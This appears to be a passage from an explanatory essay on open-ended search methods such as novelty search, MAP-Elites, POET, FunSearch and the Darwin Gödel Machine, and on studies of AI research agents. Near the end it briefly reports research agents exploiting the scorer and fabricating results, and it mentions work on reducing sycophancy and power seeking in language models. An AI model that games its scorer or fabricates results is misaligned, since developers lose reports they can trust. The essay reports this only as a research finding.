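The history supports the premise about resemblance. According to Scientific American, developing vacuum tubes for the radio industry prepared the way for electronic digital circuits. But once there was a counter that stored digits in vacuum tubes, aiming directly at an electronic digital computer worked. *The Electronic Computers, Part 4* (2017) describes the first three attempts to build one: the Atanasoff-Berry Computer, the British Colossus and ENIAC at the University of Pennsylvania. The projects were effectively independent, but the counter had helped all three get started.

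This fits a modest version of the argument, in which objectives work for near goals but fail for distant ones. Lehman and Stanley accept that a search can reach a specific objective if it is not too ambitious. The example also shows that people can have goals without sharing an objective, since the people who developed the tubes wanted better radio. Lehman and Stanley make the same point about technology, mathematics and art, which in their view advance because many people pursue different and conflicting aims. So the argument is mainly against giving a whole field one objective. It would apply most strongly to a developer who ran thousands of copies of one research agent on the same metric.

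### From mazes to science

Premise 2 is the weakest step when the argument is applied to research. Neither algorithm in the maze experiments had any understanding of mazes, so each could score robots only with a number. A researcher often has a theory of how the goal works, and so can see the value of a step that seems to lead away from it. For example, anyone who knows how a finger trap is woven will push their fingers inward before pulling them out. A commenter on the GreaterWrong review similarly argues that a standard route-finding method is far more efficient than novelty search in mazes if it has a good estimate of the remaining distance.

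Stanley and Lehman would answer that people can no longer make such estimates as goals become more ambitious, and that nobody has one for a goal like human-level intelligence. That seems right for the most distant goals, but it leaves open how far ahead a good researcher can see. The experiments can't settle this because nobody in them was looking ahead.

AI experiments also take longer than maze trials. Novelty search tried about 35,000 robots for each solution of the hard maze. At the pace of Karpathy's longer autoresearch run, 700 experiments in two days, 35,000 would take about 100 days, even with a tiny model. An agent that explores compute-intensive research questions must discard most ideas before testing them, so it has to judge which ones are promising, as users did in Picbreeder.

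Historical examples are also weak evidence because people remember the explorations that led somewhere. To show that exploring works better than aiming, one would also have to count the aimless projects that came to nothing. The NanoGPT speedrun is a counterexample, since it has a fixed objective yet gave rise to the Muon optimiser. Stanley and Lehman instead rely on natural evolution, which produced flight and human intelligence without aiming at either. But evolution had billions of years, and they acknowledge in their papers that biologists dispute how much of life's complexity selection explains.

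### Where novelty search fails, and some repairs

Novelty search's success in the maze experiments depended heavily on the maze's outer walls. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of them from the hard maze, robots could leave and roam in empty space. Novelty search solved this version in only 5 of 100 runs, and selection by closeness to the goal solved it in 2, which is not a significant difference. A robot could always earn a high novelty score by wandering off in a slightly new direction, without learning anything about the corridors.

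In the enclosed maze, Lehman and Stanley replaced the robot's endpoint with 200 positions along its path, so that 400 numbers described each behaviour. Novelty search did about as well as before, so the size of the behaviour space alone did not cause its poor results in the open maze. Its success seems to depend on whether doing something new requires a skill that the goal also requires. Research may be closer to the open maze, because an agent can keep changing datasets or combining known techniques indefinitely, and every experiment will differ from the last without making any later result easier to reach.

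The descriptor also carries human knowledge. The goal in these mazes is a place, so describing robots by where they stop already gives the search a good deal of information about the task. Lehman and Stanley tested how much this matters by varying the descriptor in the enclosed hard maze. A coarse grid of 16 squares still worked, though it took about three times as many evaluations. Novelty search did much worse when each robot was described only by its distance from the goal, solving the maze in 11 of 40 runs. Two robots on opposite sides of the maze can be equally far from the goal, so this descriptor treats them as the same, and the search can miss a stepping stone.

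Choosing a descriptor takes less knowledge than choosing a good objective, because the designer has to decide only which differences count, not which direction is better. This is easy for a maze or a walking robot, where the descriptor can be the robot's endpoint. Research ideas have no agreed equivalent, and a search that measures novelty by the distance between texts can reward new wording as readily as new substance.

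In a theoretical analysis, *Novelty search*, Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019) found that the method tends towards uniform sampling of the behaviour space, visiting every kind of behaviour about equally often. This is much better than picking networks at random, since most random networks do the same few useless things. The drawback is that the search spends as much effort on a dull region as on a promising one, so it relies on the behaviour descriptor to keep the dull regions small.

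Novelty search does more than cover the space of possible behaviours uniformly. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) report in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* that it also keeps producing evolvable candidates, meaning ones whose altered copies spread widely and evenly over that space. This continued long after the search had reached the edges of the space. The candidates it keeps are therefore good starting points for further search, whereas those in a uniform sample may not be.

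One fix is to set a minimal criterion, a requirement that a candidate must meet before its novelty counts. Lehman and Stanley take the idea from nature, where an organism can live in almost any way as long as it reproduces. In the open maze, the criterion might be that a robot has to finish inside the walls. For a research agent, it might be that the code runs and the result holds up when repeated. Such a rule removes much pointless variety without setting an objective. However, it doesn't separate trivial results from important ones, and whoever writes it has to know enough to avoid excluding stepping stones to later discoveries.

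Another fix is to restore the objective as one influence among others. Novelty search does not reward improving a solution once it has been found, so Lehman and Stanley suggest using it to find rough solutions and then optimising the best of them. A search can also reward novelty and progress towards the objective together. They report that when Jean-Baptiste Mouret tried this on the maze in 2009, novelty alone found solutions fastest, but combining it with the objective produced more exact ones. Quality-diversity methods use the objective only to compare candidates of the same kind.

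## Keeping an archive of different good solutions

Quality-diversity methods search for performance and variety at the same time. Cully and Demiris (2017), in *Quality and Diversity Optimization*, define the aim as finding a large collection of solutions that covers the space of behaviour descriptors and is as diverse and high-performing as possible. Both novelty search and quality-diversity search will keep a clumsy robot if no earlier robot moved like it, but quality-diversity search replaces it after finding a better robot that moves in a similar way.

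Restricting competition to solutions of the same kind matters because, as Lehman and Stanley pointed out, a speed contest among bears, badgers, butterflies and bacteria will never produce the fastest butterfly.

### MAP-Elites

The most popular of these methods is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) describe in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. It works like this:

1. Choose a score to raise and a few behaviour descriptors. Divide each descriptor into intervals, so that every combination of intervals is one cell of a grid.
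2. Generate some random candidates, score them and put each in its cell. If two land in the same cell, keep the better one.
3. Pick a filled cell at random and make an altered copy of its occupant.
4. Score the copy and work out which cell it belongs to, which may not be its parent's.
5. If that cell is empty, or the copy beats the occupant, store the copy. Otherwise discard it.
6. Go back to step 3.

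Let f(x) be the score of candidate x, b(x) its cell, and M(b(x)) the occupant of that cell. A copy x′ replaces the occupant of its cell only if f(x′) > f(M(b(x′))), so the occupants of other cells don't affect the decision.

Suppose a developer uses MAP-Elites to find better ways to train language models. One descriptor is the part of a standard training recipe that a run changes, and the other is the size of the model. The score is the share of test questions that the trained model answers correctly. After a while the archive holds these (made-up) scores:

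| Part changed | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Architecture | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Data | 0.57 | 0.66 | empty |

A new run trains a small model with a different kind of attention layer and scores 0.61. It replaces the run that scored 0.58 in its cell of the archive, although the best run overall scores 0.74. A search that kept only the best run, or even the best five, would have discarded it.

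Eight cells are filled, so each later step has a one in eight chance of picking the 0.61 run as a parent. Say one of its copies uses the same layer in a medium model and scores 0.69, beating the 0.65 there. A copy of that run with a large model then scores 0.77, beating both the 0.70 in its cell and the old record of 0.74. The layer's lead over the previous occupant grew from 0.03 to 0.07 as the model grew, which nobody could have predicted from the small run's score. The lead could just as well have shrunk, in which case the developer would have paid for two larger runs and learned only that the idea doesn't scale.

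### Novelty search with local competition

Lehman and Stanley's 2011 method, novelty search with local competition, gives each candidate two scores and uses no grid. The first score is the candidate's sparseness, as in plain novelty search. The second, local score is the number of its nearest neighbours in descriptor space that it outperforms. A candidate that beats 12 of its 15 neighbours gets a local score of 12, even if all 15 are poor compared with the whole population. The search selects for both scores at once.

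They tried it on simulated creatures whose bodies and movements both evolved. The descriptors were height, mass and number of active joints, and performance was walking speed. According to Cully and Demiris, the final population contained 1,000 species, from slow, massive quadrupeds to light one-legged hoppers.

Nobody has to fix the boundaries between kinds in advance, which helps when the range of possible behaviour is unknown. The drawback is that a candidate's competitors keep changing. Mouret and Clune note that early in a run, when the archive is nearly empty, a candidate's nearest neighbours may be nothing like it. The original version also kept the first solution of each type in the archive and never replaced it with a better one.

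### Go-Explore

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding some of what it does, and it struggles when rewards are rare. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, attribute this to two problems: detachment, where the algorithm loses track of promising places it has already reached, and derailment, where its random exploratory actions keep it from getting back to them.

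Go-Explore keeps an archive of states, such as positions in a video game, along with the actions that led to each. It picks a state, restores the simulator to that point, and then takes random actions. It groups similar states into cells, adds any new cell to the archive, and replaces the stored route to a known cell when it finds a shorter or higher-scoring one. A fixed list of actions fails when anything in the game varies, so a final stage trains a neural network on the best routes while adding random disturbances.

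In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and put it on a particular shelf. There were four shelves, two of them behind latched doors, and the arm earned a reward only when the object reached the right one. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, earned no reward in a billion frames of training. Go-Explore found routes to all four shelves, and the networks trained on those routes succeeded in 99% of trials. Ecoffet and colleagues also ran an algorithm that used the same cells and earned a bonus for exploring them, but did not return to a stored state before exploring. It never put the object on the target shelf, even with 50 times as many frames as Go-Explore's exploration stage, so good descriptors were not enough by themselves.

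### POET

In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) also had the algorithm generate the tasks. POET keeps a set of obstacle courses, each paired with a neural network that controls a two-legged walker.

1. Start with flat ground and an untrained walker.
2. Train each walker on its own course.
3. Once a walker scores 200 on its course, make altered copies of that course, for instance with wider gaps or taller stumps.
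4. Reject any copy on which its walker scores below 50 or above 300, since it is too hard or too easy to learn from. Give priority to the copies least like other courses.
5. Every so often, try each walker on the other courses. If it beats the resident walker, it takes over.
6. When there are more than 20 courses, remove the oldest.

Step 5 lets a solution to one problem become a stepping stone to another. In one run, the walker on flat ground learned to shuffle on its knees. A copy moved to a course with small stumps, kept tripping, and eventually learned to stand up and jump. POET then transferred the standing walker back to the flat course, where it scored 349. The kneeling walker scored 309 with the same amount of training.

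Wang and colleagues tested whether the detour was necessary by training new walkers directly on each of three courses that POET had created and solved. A course counts as solved if the walker reaches the end and scores at least 230. The best of five direct attempts scored 17.9 on the course with gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on the course with stumps. A walker loses 100 points for falling, so these walkers had learned to stand still in front of the first serious obstacle, which is the same kind of deception as in the mazes.

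This comparison favours POET, because Wang and colleagues picked the courses after POET had solved them. They concede that POET can't guarantee reaching any particular target. Comparing POET with and without transfers is fairer, since both versions generate their own courses. POET solved some courses in the hardest category in all three runs with transfers, but none without them.

Of these four methods, only POET generates its own problems. In MAP-Elites and novelty search with local competition, people choose the descriptors and the score, and the search fills the space those descriptors define. Mouret and Clune accept that MAP-Elites can't add new types of cell and so, by definition, can't show open-ended evolution. Go-Explore discovers new cells, but the game and its rewards stay the same. In POET, the courses change too, and each new one is a task that no walker has trained on.

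However, POET can invent only a narrow range of problems. Its designers described every course by its stump height, gap width, step height, number of steps and surface roughness, and they set a maximum for each. The rule for scoring a walk never changes. POET can thus make the walking problem harder, but it can't create a different task, such as swimming. A new research question, by contrast, requires someone to decide what to measure. The follow-up paper, *Enhanced POET* (2020), aims for unbounded invention and acknowledges that the original still struggled to balance creativity with optimisation.

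### Choices in designing an archive

The behaviour descriptors determine which candidates compete with each other for a place in the archive. People can choose features they care about, or features they think separate one route to the goal from another. The second choice can help a lot when they know the problem well. On the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points when its cells were downscaled screen images, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method. When Ecoffet and colleagues instead used the room, position, level and keys held as descriptors, the average rose to 1,731,645.

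If the descriptors miss an important difference, unlike candidates share a cell, and the one that scores better now replaces the one with more potential. The archive can look full and healthy while this happens. One warning sign is that the best score stops rising, then rises again after someone changes the descriptors. In the training example, a run that changes both the optimiser and the data has no obvious cell, so it might displace a good run that changes only one of them.

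A fine grid keeps more stepping stones, but each cell gets fewer attempts. Mouret and Clune evolved soft robots on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, and MAP-Elites filled far more of them than the ordinary evolutionary algorithms did. But its solutions were further from the best known for their cells, probably because it had spread its evaluations over so many. The number of cells also multiplies with each added descriptor, so six descriptors with ten intervals each make a million cells. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) mention one remedy in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, which is to divide the space into irregular regions whose number the designer sets directly. Another is to start with large cells and split them later. If the grid is too fine, many cells are filled, but with weak solutions that vary a lot between runs. If it is too coarse, a few similar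 candidates take over, and with only a single cell MAP-Elites becomes an ordinary hill-climber.

The default way to pick parents is to give every filled cell an equal chance. This is simple and lets any solution in the archive become a parent, but in a large archive it wastes many attempts on unpromising ones. Cully and Demiris propose a curiosity score that rises when a parent's offspring enter the archive and falls when they don't, and they report that it outperformed every other selection rule they tested. But in Mouret and Clune's early trials, biased selection did no better than equal chances. Calamita, Mendicini and colleagues (2026), in *From Admission to Retention*, studied an archive without a grid and found that moderately favouring high-scoring parents made no real difference. Strongly favouring them cut coverage, the share of cells filled, from almost 100% to 52% on a simulated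 walking task. The best score hardly changed, so tracking it alone would not have revealed this loss.

Curiosity may do better because it rewards parents for what their offspring achieved, whereas Calamita and colleagues used signals available before a candidate has any offspring. They also found that candidates with few ancestors tended to produce offspring that entered the archive, while candidates with many ancestors tended to produce offspring that were still there 1,000 generations later. But choosing parents by number of ancestors didn't improve the search either.

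The last choice is when to discard solutions. Replacing weaker solutions keeps the archive small and raises its quality, but in archives without a grid it can cause what Cully and Demiris call erosion. Slightly better candidates from the middle of the space repeatedly replace unusual ones at the edges, until the edges are empty and the middle is crowded. Erosion happened with walking robots, where slow gaits were easier to find than fast ones or sharp turns. It is visible in a map of the archive over time, but the average score would still rise. A fixed grid prevents erosion because a candidate can replace only the occupant of its own cell.

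Grids have a different weakness when scores are noisy. A method that scored well because of one lucky training run can stay in its cell indefinitely while better methods are rejected, and only rerunning it would show that its score was too high.

Periodically erasing most of an archive can improve it. Cully and Demiris describe experiments with MAP-Elites in which researchers erased all but 10 solutions every 100,000 generations. In some setups, the archive ended up with 20% more filled cells and 50% higher average quality.

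### Do archives supply better stepping stones?

On some problems, keeping an archive of different solutions provably helps a search find better ones. *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (Qian, Xue and Wang, 2024) compares MAP-Elites with an algorithm that keeps the same number of solutions but always discards the worst one overall. One of its problems is to choose at most k items from a set so as to maximise a value that has diminishing returns. With the number of items chosen as its descriptor, MAP-Elites reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value in polynomial expected time. On some instances, the other algorithm needs exponential time to reach even about half. MAP-Elites does better because small sets of items have their own cells and are kept despite their low scores, so the search can build on them one item at a time. The proof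 depends on a descriptor that suits the problem, and nobody has such a guarantee for research ideas.

Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019), in *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?*, retried the task where Woolley and Stanley's search had failed, which was to re-create pictures that people had bred. Quality-diversity did far better than searching for resemblance alone. This complicates the earlier lesson, because the quality-diversity algorithm, MAP-Elites, also used a target picture. Having a target was apparently less harmful than making all the candidates compete with one another to match it.

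Robot experiments provide the most direct evidence about stepping stones. In *MAP-Elites enables Powerful Stepping Stones and Diversity for Modular Robotics*, Nordmoen, Veenstra and colleagues (2020) evolved robots built from standard modules, with 30 runs per method. MAP-Elites produced faster robots than either a search for speed alone or a search for both speed and diversity. It also did best when evolution continued on two harder terrains. But the other two methods did just as well on those terrains when they started from the MAP-Elites archive instead of their own populations. This suggests that the advantage came more from the stored robots than from how MAP-Elites continued the search.

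Nordmoen and colleagues also traced the robots' ancestries and found that those from MAP-Elites descended from a wider range of body types. A model based on the variety and quality of ancestors explained 91% of the variation in the best speed. But variety and speed both rise during a run, whatever the cause, so this figure is weaker evidence than it seems that varied ancestors lead to faster robots.

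In other experiments, archives gave no advantage in finding the single best solution. In *Quality and Diversity in Evolutionary Modular Robotics* (2020), MAP-Elites without the curiosity score only matched a search for speed alone on modular robots. Mouret and Clune's results were mixed. MAP-Elites found better neural networks than direct search on a deceptive pattern-recognition task, but its best soft robot was not significantly faster than those of the other methods. They described these data as preliminary.

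The most serious challenge comes from *Objectives Are All You Need* (Boldi, Ding and Spector, 2023), which dropped the archive from the search and split the objective into parts. One of its tasks was the knight's tour, in which a chess knight must visit all 64 squares exactly once. The task is deceptive because a path that covers 63 squares may look nothing like one that covers 64. The paper divided the board into regions and counted the squares visited in each. To select each parent, the algorithm went through the regions in random order, each time keeping only the remaining candidates that did best on that region. With 16 or 64 regions, it found longer tours than MAP-Elites. It also solved a deceptive maze faster, although MAP-Elites generally explored more widely on tasks without deception.

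This method still protects specialists, because a candidate that is good at one corner of the board can survive even if its total score is low. Someone also has to know that splitting the board by region is useful, and choosing a descriptor takes similar knowledge. The result therefore casts doubt on whether a search needs an archive, but it doesn't show that a single fixed score is enough.

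## Running open-ended search with language models

MAP-Elites and the other archive methods change candidates at random and compare them on features that people chose in advance. Neither step suits AI research well, because a random change to a training script usually stops it from running, and research ideas have no obvious behaviour descriptor. Language models can instead read an earlier candidate and write a new version that is likely to work. They can also judge which candidates are interesting enough to keep or build on, as Picbreeder's users did by eye.

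### Proposing changes: FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, uses a language model only to propose changes. One of its test problems was the cap set problem, which uses a grid where every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2 and lines wrap around at the edges. A cap set is a collection of points in this grid with no three on a line. In two dimensions, the largest cap set has four of the nine points. In eight dimensions, nobody knows the largest size, and there are far too many collections to try them all, but a program can check any one quickly.

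FunSearch looks for a short program that builds a cap set, instead of looking for the points directly:

1. People write a fixed outline that adds points one at a time in order of priority and skips any point that would complete a line. They leave the function that sets the priorities for the model to improve, and supply a trivial first version.
2. FunSearch picks two earlier versions of the function from its archive and puts them in a prompt, the worse one first.
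3. The language model writes the next version in the sequence.
4. The verifier runs the whole program and counts the points in the cap set. It rejects programs that crash, take too long or break the rules.
5. FunSearch stores each valid program with its score and returns to step 2.

The archive consists of several separate populations, called islands, and both programs in a prompt come from the same island, so a lucky program can't take over the whole archive at once. Every few hours FunSearch empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each one with a good program from an island that survived.

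FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, beating the previous record of 496. It needed around a million samples from the model, which is practical when the verifier takes seconds. A million autoresearch experiments, at five minutes each, would take one machine more than nine years.

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's 2025 successor to FunSearch, needs only thousands of samples. It uses stronger models, which can edit whole programs instead of one function, and it combines islands with a grid like the one in MAP-Elites. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dates from 1969.

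People still chose the problems and wrote the verifiers for both systems. The islands keep different programs only because one may eventually score higher, so neither system would keep a program for raising an interesting new question.

### Judging what is interesting: OMNI-EPIC and Intelligent Go-Explore

Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia gave language models the second job. Its OMNI system (the name stands for Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness) asked a model to suggest the next task for an agent, within a simulated world that people had built. Science News' *Can we train AI to be creative?* describes two systems that the laboratory presented in May 2024. One of them, OMNI-EPIC, also writes the code for the tasks:

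1. The archive starts with a few example tasks in a physics simulator, such as crossing a bridge or kicking a ball through posts. Each has a description in words and a program that runs it.
2. OMNI-EPIC picks a task, and a language model writes the description and code for a variation.
3. Another language model, the interestingness judge, decides whether the new task is novel, creative, fun, useful and neither too easy nor too hard.
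4. If the task passes, an agent trains on it by trial and error.
5. OMNI-EPIC stores the task, the trained agent and whether it succeeded, then returns to step 2.

POET could vary only five features of an obstacle course. Because OMNI-EPIC writes code, it can invent different kinds of tasks, and these included football with two goals, a search-and-rescue mission in a building and clearing dishes from restaurant tables. It had invented more than 200 tasks when the team stopped the experiment because of computing costs. The variety surprised the team, but their surprise is a weak test of how well such a system works, which is hard to measure objectively.

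The other system, Intelligent Go-Explore, is easier to score because it plays games with a known goal. The original Go-Explore used hand-written rules to pick a stored state to return to. In Intelligent Go-Explore, GPT-4 picks a promising state, chooses the actions to take from it and decides whether the result is "interestingly new" enough to store. In a text game about collecting coins in a maze, the system won 22 of 25 games, while the four methods it was compared with won none. But those methods had no archive of states to return to, and returning to earlier states had already helped the original Go-Explore a great deal, so the result can't show how much GPT-4's judgement contributed.

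Jakob Foerster of the University of Oxford told Science News that these systems are not truly open-ended, since the language models learned from human data and no longer change. Julian Togelius of New York University called such models "super normie", but thought this might help them choose things that are "novel but not too novel". Both comments suggest that using an unchanging model as the judge could limit research, because the model acts as a kind of fixed objective, so any stepping stone it always rates as uninteresting will never enter the archive.

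### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Clune's group and the company Sakana AI also searched for better agents. Their Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) starts with one coding agent and repeatedly picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The chosen agent rewrites its own scaffold, for example by adding a better editing tool, while the underlying language model stays the same. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

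Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a test made from real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50%. A version without the archive, which always continued from the latest agent, did worse. This supports branching from earlier agents, but the search was aimed at a score that people had chosen in advance.

### Six strategies on machine-learning research

*Heuresis* (2026) compared search strategies directly on machine-learning research in June 2026. It built all six from the same components:

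- a greedy baseline, which builds on the best result so far
- MAP-Elites and Go-Explore, which keep archives
- Islands, which evolves separate populations
- Curiosity and Omni, which steer the search towards unfamiliar ideas

The agents worked in three domains: training a language model from scratch, reinforcement learning, and unlearning, which means making a trained model forget particular data. The study scored 3,222 runs on the quality of their results and the diversity and novelty of their ideas.

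No idea was rated "Original", and only a few had as little as "Minor Similarity" to earlier work. Across all strategies and domains, only one of these few ranked in the top ten for quality, and the highest-scoring ideas used known methods.

Some strategies led to higher-scoring ideas and others to more novel ones, so a developer can choose where along this trade-off to search. But no strategy expanded what the study calls the quality-novelty frontier, because none found ideas that improved on the existing combinations of quality and novelty.

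This is evidence against the hope that a better archive will make current agents inventive. It is weaker evidence against the value of novel ideas as stepping stones, which need not score well themselves. Known recipes benefit from years of work by many people, while a new idea in these runs was developed only within a single search. Testing the most novel ideas as stepping stones would require developing them further and seeing what they led to.

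The novelty rating measures how closely an idea resembles earlier work. Missing a precedent would make an idea look more original than it is, so missed precedents can't explain why no idea was rated "Original". An overly strict rater could explain it, since almost any idea resembles earlier work in some way. Jaffe and Sherburn's experts produced no inventions either, so it would help to know how often good human ideas earn the top rating.

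Ratings by language models are also sensitive to small changes in the input, according to *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation* (2025), so two descriptions of the same idea can get different ratings. Comparisons between strategies are more trustworthy than the absolute ratings if the same rater judges all the ideas and no strategy tends to produce wording that the rater favours.

Research agents sometimes exploit the scorer instead of doing the task. *Heuresis* confirmed 40 fabrications in 1,628 runs. A search therefore has to check results before building on them.

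### Does a broader search raise the score?

*Heuresis* examined whether a search finds novel ideas. Many developers would accept a higher score from familiar ideas, and it is less clear whether a broad search helps achieve that. Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, made agents propose ideas that were more alike and measured the effect. Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, compared six existing agents under the same conditions. Three other groups built new systems: Juneja, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery*; Virk, Edds and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmResearch*; and Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*.

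| Study | Models | Tasks and runs | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audran-Reiss and colleagues, November 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | 22 Kaggle contests, 10 runs each | The prompt asked for similar ideas instead of varied ones | Medal rate fell from 45.5% to 38.6% with one scaffold and from 47.0% to 38.6% with another |
| Zou and colleagues, May 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 18 research tasks, 3 runs each | The search strategy | No significant link between the diversity of solutions and the final score |
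| Juneja and colleagues, June 2026 | o3 for ideas, Gemini 3 Flash for code | 22 tasks, 3 runs each | A model, instead of a formula, chose which attempt to extend | Average score 15.3% higher than leading methods, in relative terms |
| Virk and colleagues, July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 optimisation tasks, 1 run each | Agents started with fresh contexts on separate branches | Beat one rival system on 13 tasks and another on 10 |
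| Choi and colleagues, September 2026 | Gemini Deep Solver for code | 10 tasks, 3 runs each | The search chose among groups of related ideas | 1.6 and 4.9 points above the best rival on two kinds of task |

#### Evidence from Kaggle contests

MLE-bench tests agents on 75 machine-learning contests from the website Kaggle. An agent wins a medal if its score would have placed it high enough among the human entrants. Before their experiment, Audran-Reiss and colleagues analysed 11,000 runs by six language models. They measured how varied the model designs were in each agent's first five ideas for a task. Agents with more varied ideas won more medals, with a correlation of 0.57.

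That correlation could simply reflect ability, since o3 and the two gpt-oss models scored high on both diversity and medals, while three weaker models scored low on both. The experiment in the table is better evidence because it kept the model the same and changed the prompt.

About half of the drop in medals came from just two contests, on converting written text to its spoken form. The agents that had to propose similar ideas kept trying to use a model called T5, and their runs kept timing out. The other agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they also tried approaches that worked. So diversity helped partly because agents that failed to carry out one idea had others to try. Audran-Reiss and colleagues expect this benefit to shrink as agents get better at coding, while the value of exploring different directions may grow. DeepSeek R1 is now an old model, so the effect may differ in size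 for current agents.

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of MLE-bench, found less to gain from sophisticated search. It treated an agent as a search policy, which picks the attempt to work on next, and a set of operators, which draft, debug or improve a solution. According to *ScienceFlow* (2026), the study found that advanced policies such as evolutionary search brought only marginal gains when the agent kept the operators of AIDE, an earlier research agent, and that the operators were a major bottleneck. Exploring many branches helps little if the agent makes the same sort of small edit on each of them.

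#### Evidence from FML-bench

Zou and colleagues separated strategy from coding skill by giving six agents the same model, the same code editor and 100 experiments per run, so that the agents differed mainly in how they chose what to try. They measured improvement as a share of the range between the metric's worst and best possible scores. The most complex agent, the second version of The AI Scientist, explores a tree of experiments and averaged 0.193. The simplest, Autoresearch, uses greedy search and averaged 0.192. The other four scored between 0.132 and 0.178.

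To measure diversity, the study grouped similar versions of the code and divided the number of groups by the number of valid experiments. This ratio had almost no correlation with the final improvement (0.012). Runs tended to improve slightly more if they moved further from the starting code (0.115) and slightly less if their changes spread in many directions (−0.140). These two correlations were statistically significant, but neither would remain so after a standard correction for the twelve measures tested.

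Zou and colleagues found no link between diversity and improvement, but they pooled runs from all 18 tasks, and typical improvements ranged from almost nothing on one task to about 0.9 on another. Such large differences between tasks could hide a modest effect of diversity within each task.

Zou, Lam and colleagues (2025) reported the opposite in *FML-bench*, an earlier edition of the same benchmark. Diversity went with greater improvement on several of its eight tasks. They measured diversity by how far each version of the code lay from the average of its run. The 2026 study also includes this measure, which it calls "spread", and found a positive but not significant correlation of 0.094. The two editions therefore conflict less than their main results suggest. The later one is the better test of strategy because it has more tasks and controls for the code editor.

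Zou and colleagues attribute the near-tie between a simple agent, autoresearch, and a more complex one, The AI Scientist, to how common improvements are on each task. A greedy search makes quick progress when small edits often raise the score, but gets stuck when most edits fail. On a task about learning image features without labels, autoresearch improved the score by only 0.003, compared with 0.113 for The AI Scientist. On a task about protecting the privacy of training data, autoresearch was ahead, with 0.575 against 0.482.

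#### Evidence from new search systems

Agents that run for hours often settle on one approach and then keep refining it. In SwarmResearch, Virk and colleagues attribute this to two features of the scaffold: the agent's context fills up with the history of one approach, and the agent keeps only one version of the program. Their system has a coordinating agent that sees a summary of every attempt and starts other agents on separate branches of the code. Some of these agents begin with an empty context and look for new approaches, while others inherit an earlier agent's history and refine its work.

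The most striking result comes from a case study on making a language model generate text faster. SwarmResearch reached a 4.58x speedup after about 11 hours, while autoresearch reached 1.80x after about 12 hours, both with Claude Opus 4.8. The broader comparison in the table is less reliable. Virk and colleagues ran each method only once per task, and they chose five of the 15 tasks because they reward changes of approach over tuning. One rival also cost less than half as much to run and had performed better on some problems with a different model.

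They also ran a better-controlled test in which every method had 60 attempts and the coordinator could only choose which branch to extend. The coordinator beat the best fixed schedule of parallel and successive attempts on four of five tasks. It ran on a stronger model than the agents it directed, but it couldn't give them ideas. The result is better evidence for adjusting breadth during a search than for breadth itself.

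ARTS addresses a different problem, which is that a low score can come from a bad idea or from a bad implementation of a good one. A reasoning model reads the code and logs of earlier attempts before deciding which to extend. In one example, it picks an attempt that scored 0.10 because it infers from the logs that the attempt's model was trained too briefly, and the next version scores 0.55.

On a maze task, the best human solution gives the agent a memory of where it has been. The older search methods were broad enough to find this stepping stone, but they dropped it based on an early score, when training was unstable. ARTS with o3 repeatedly returned to the idea, then moved away from it as its context grew. A much smaller model, which Juneja and colleagues kept training on the history of the search, went back to the idea and made it work.

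AIM, from Google and the University of Wisconsin-Madison, groups similar ideas into clusters and ranks the clusters and the ideas within them. It then decides for each parallel attempt whether to pursue a promising cluster or a neglected one. An auditor checks whether the code implements the intended idea and corrects the record if it doesn't. Choi and colleagues tested the complete system against its rivals, so the gains in the table may not all come from breadth.

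Like Zou and colleagues, they find in their theoretical analysis that breadth helps more when good directions are rare. If a share p of all directions is good, the chance that at least one of k independent picks is good is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When half the directions are good, going from five picks to ten raises this chance only from 97% to 99.9%. When one in 20 is good, it raises the chance from 23% to 40%. But with more picks, each direction gets a smaller share of the budget, so a good one may look bad.

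### Why the results differ

The studies measure "diversity" differently. Audran-Reiss and colleagues counted the kinds of model in an agent's first five ideas, whereas Zou and colleagues compared the code over a whole run. These measures can disagree, because code can change a lot without any change of approach, and a one-line edit can introduce a new idea. *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research* (2026), which tested six frontier models on the autoresearch task for 100 rounds each, suggests that the choice of measure matters. The models were about equally likely to propose something they had not already tried, but differed greatly in how often they turned to a new set of variables. Of the study's novelty and value measures, how often a model turned to new variables had the strongest positive link with performance. With only six models, though, this may simply be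 because the better models were better in general.

How much a broad search helps also depends on the task. In a contest with well-known solutions, an agent does well by quickly picking a standard method and tuning it. A broad search can find more when the whole approach can change, as in speeding up text generation. This could also explain why asking for novelty hurts in some settings and not in others. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents looked for training methods to reduce two faults in language models, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and power seeking. In one version, the agents could test a proposal only if a Claude Sonnet 5 judge with web search found it surprising enough. These agents did better than unfiltered ones on sycophancy and equally well on power seeking.

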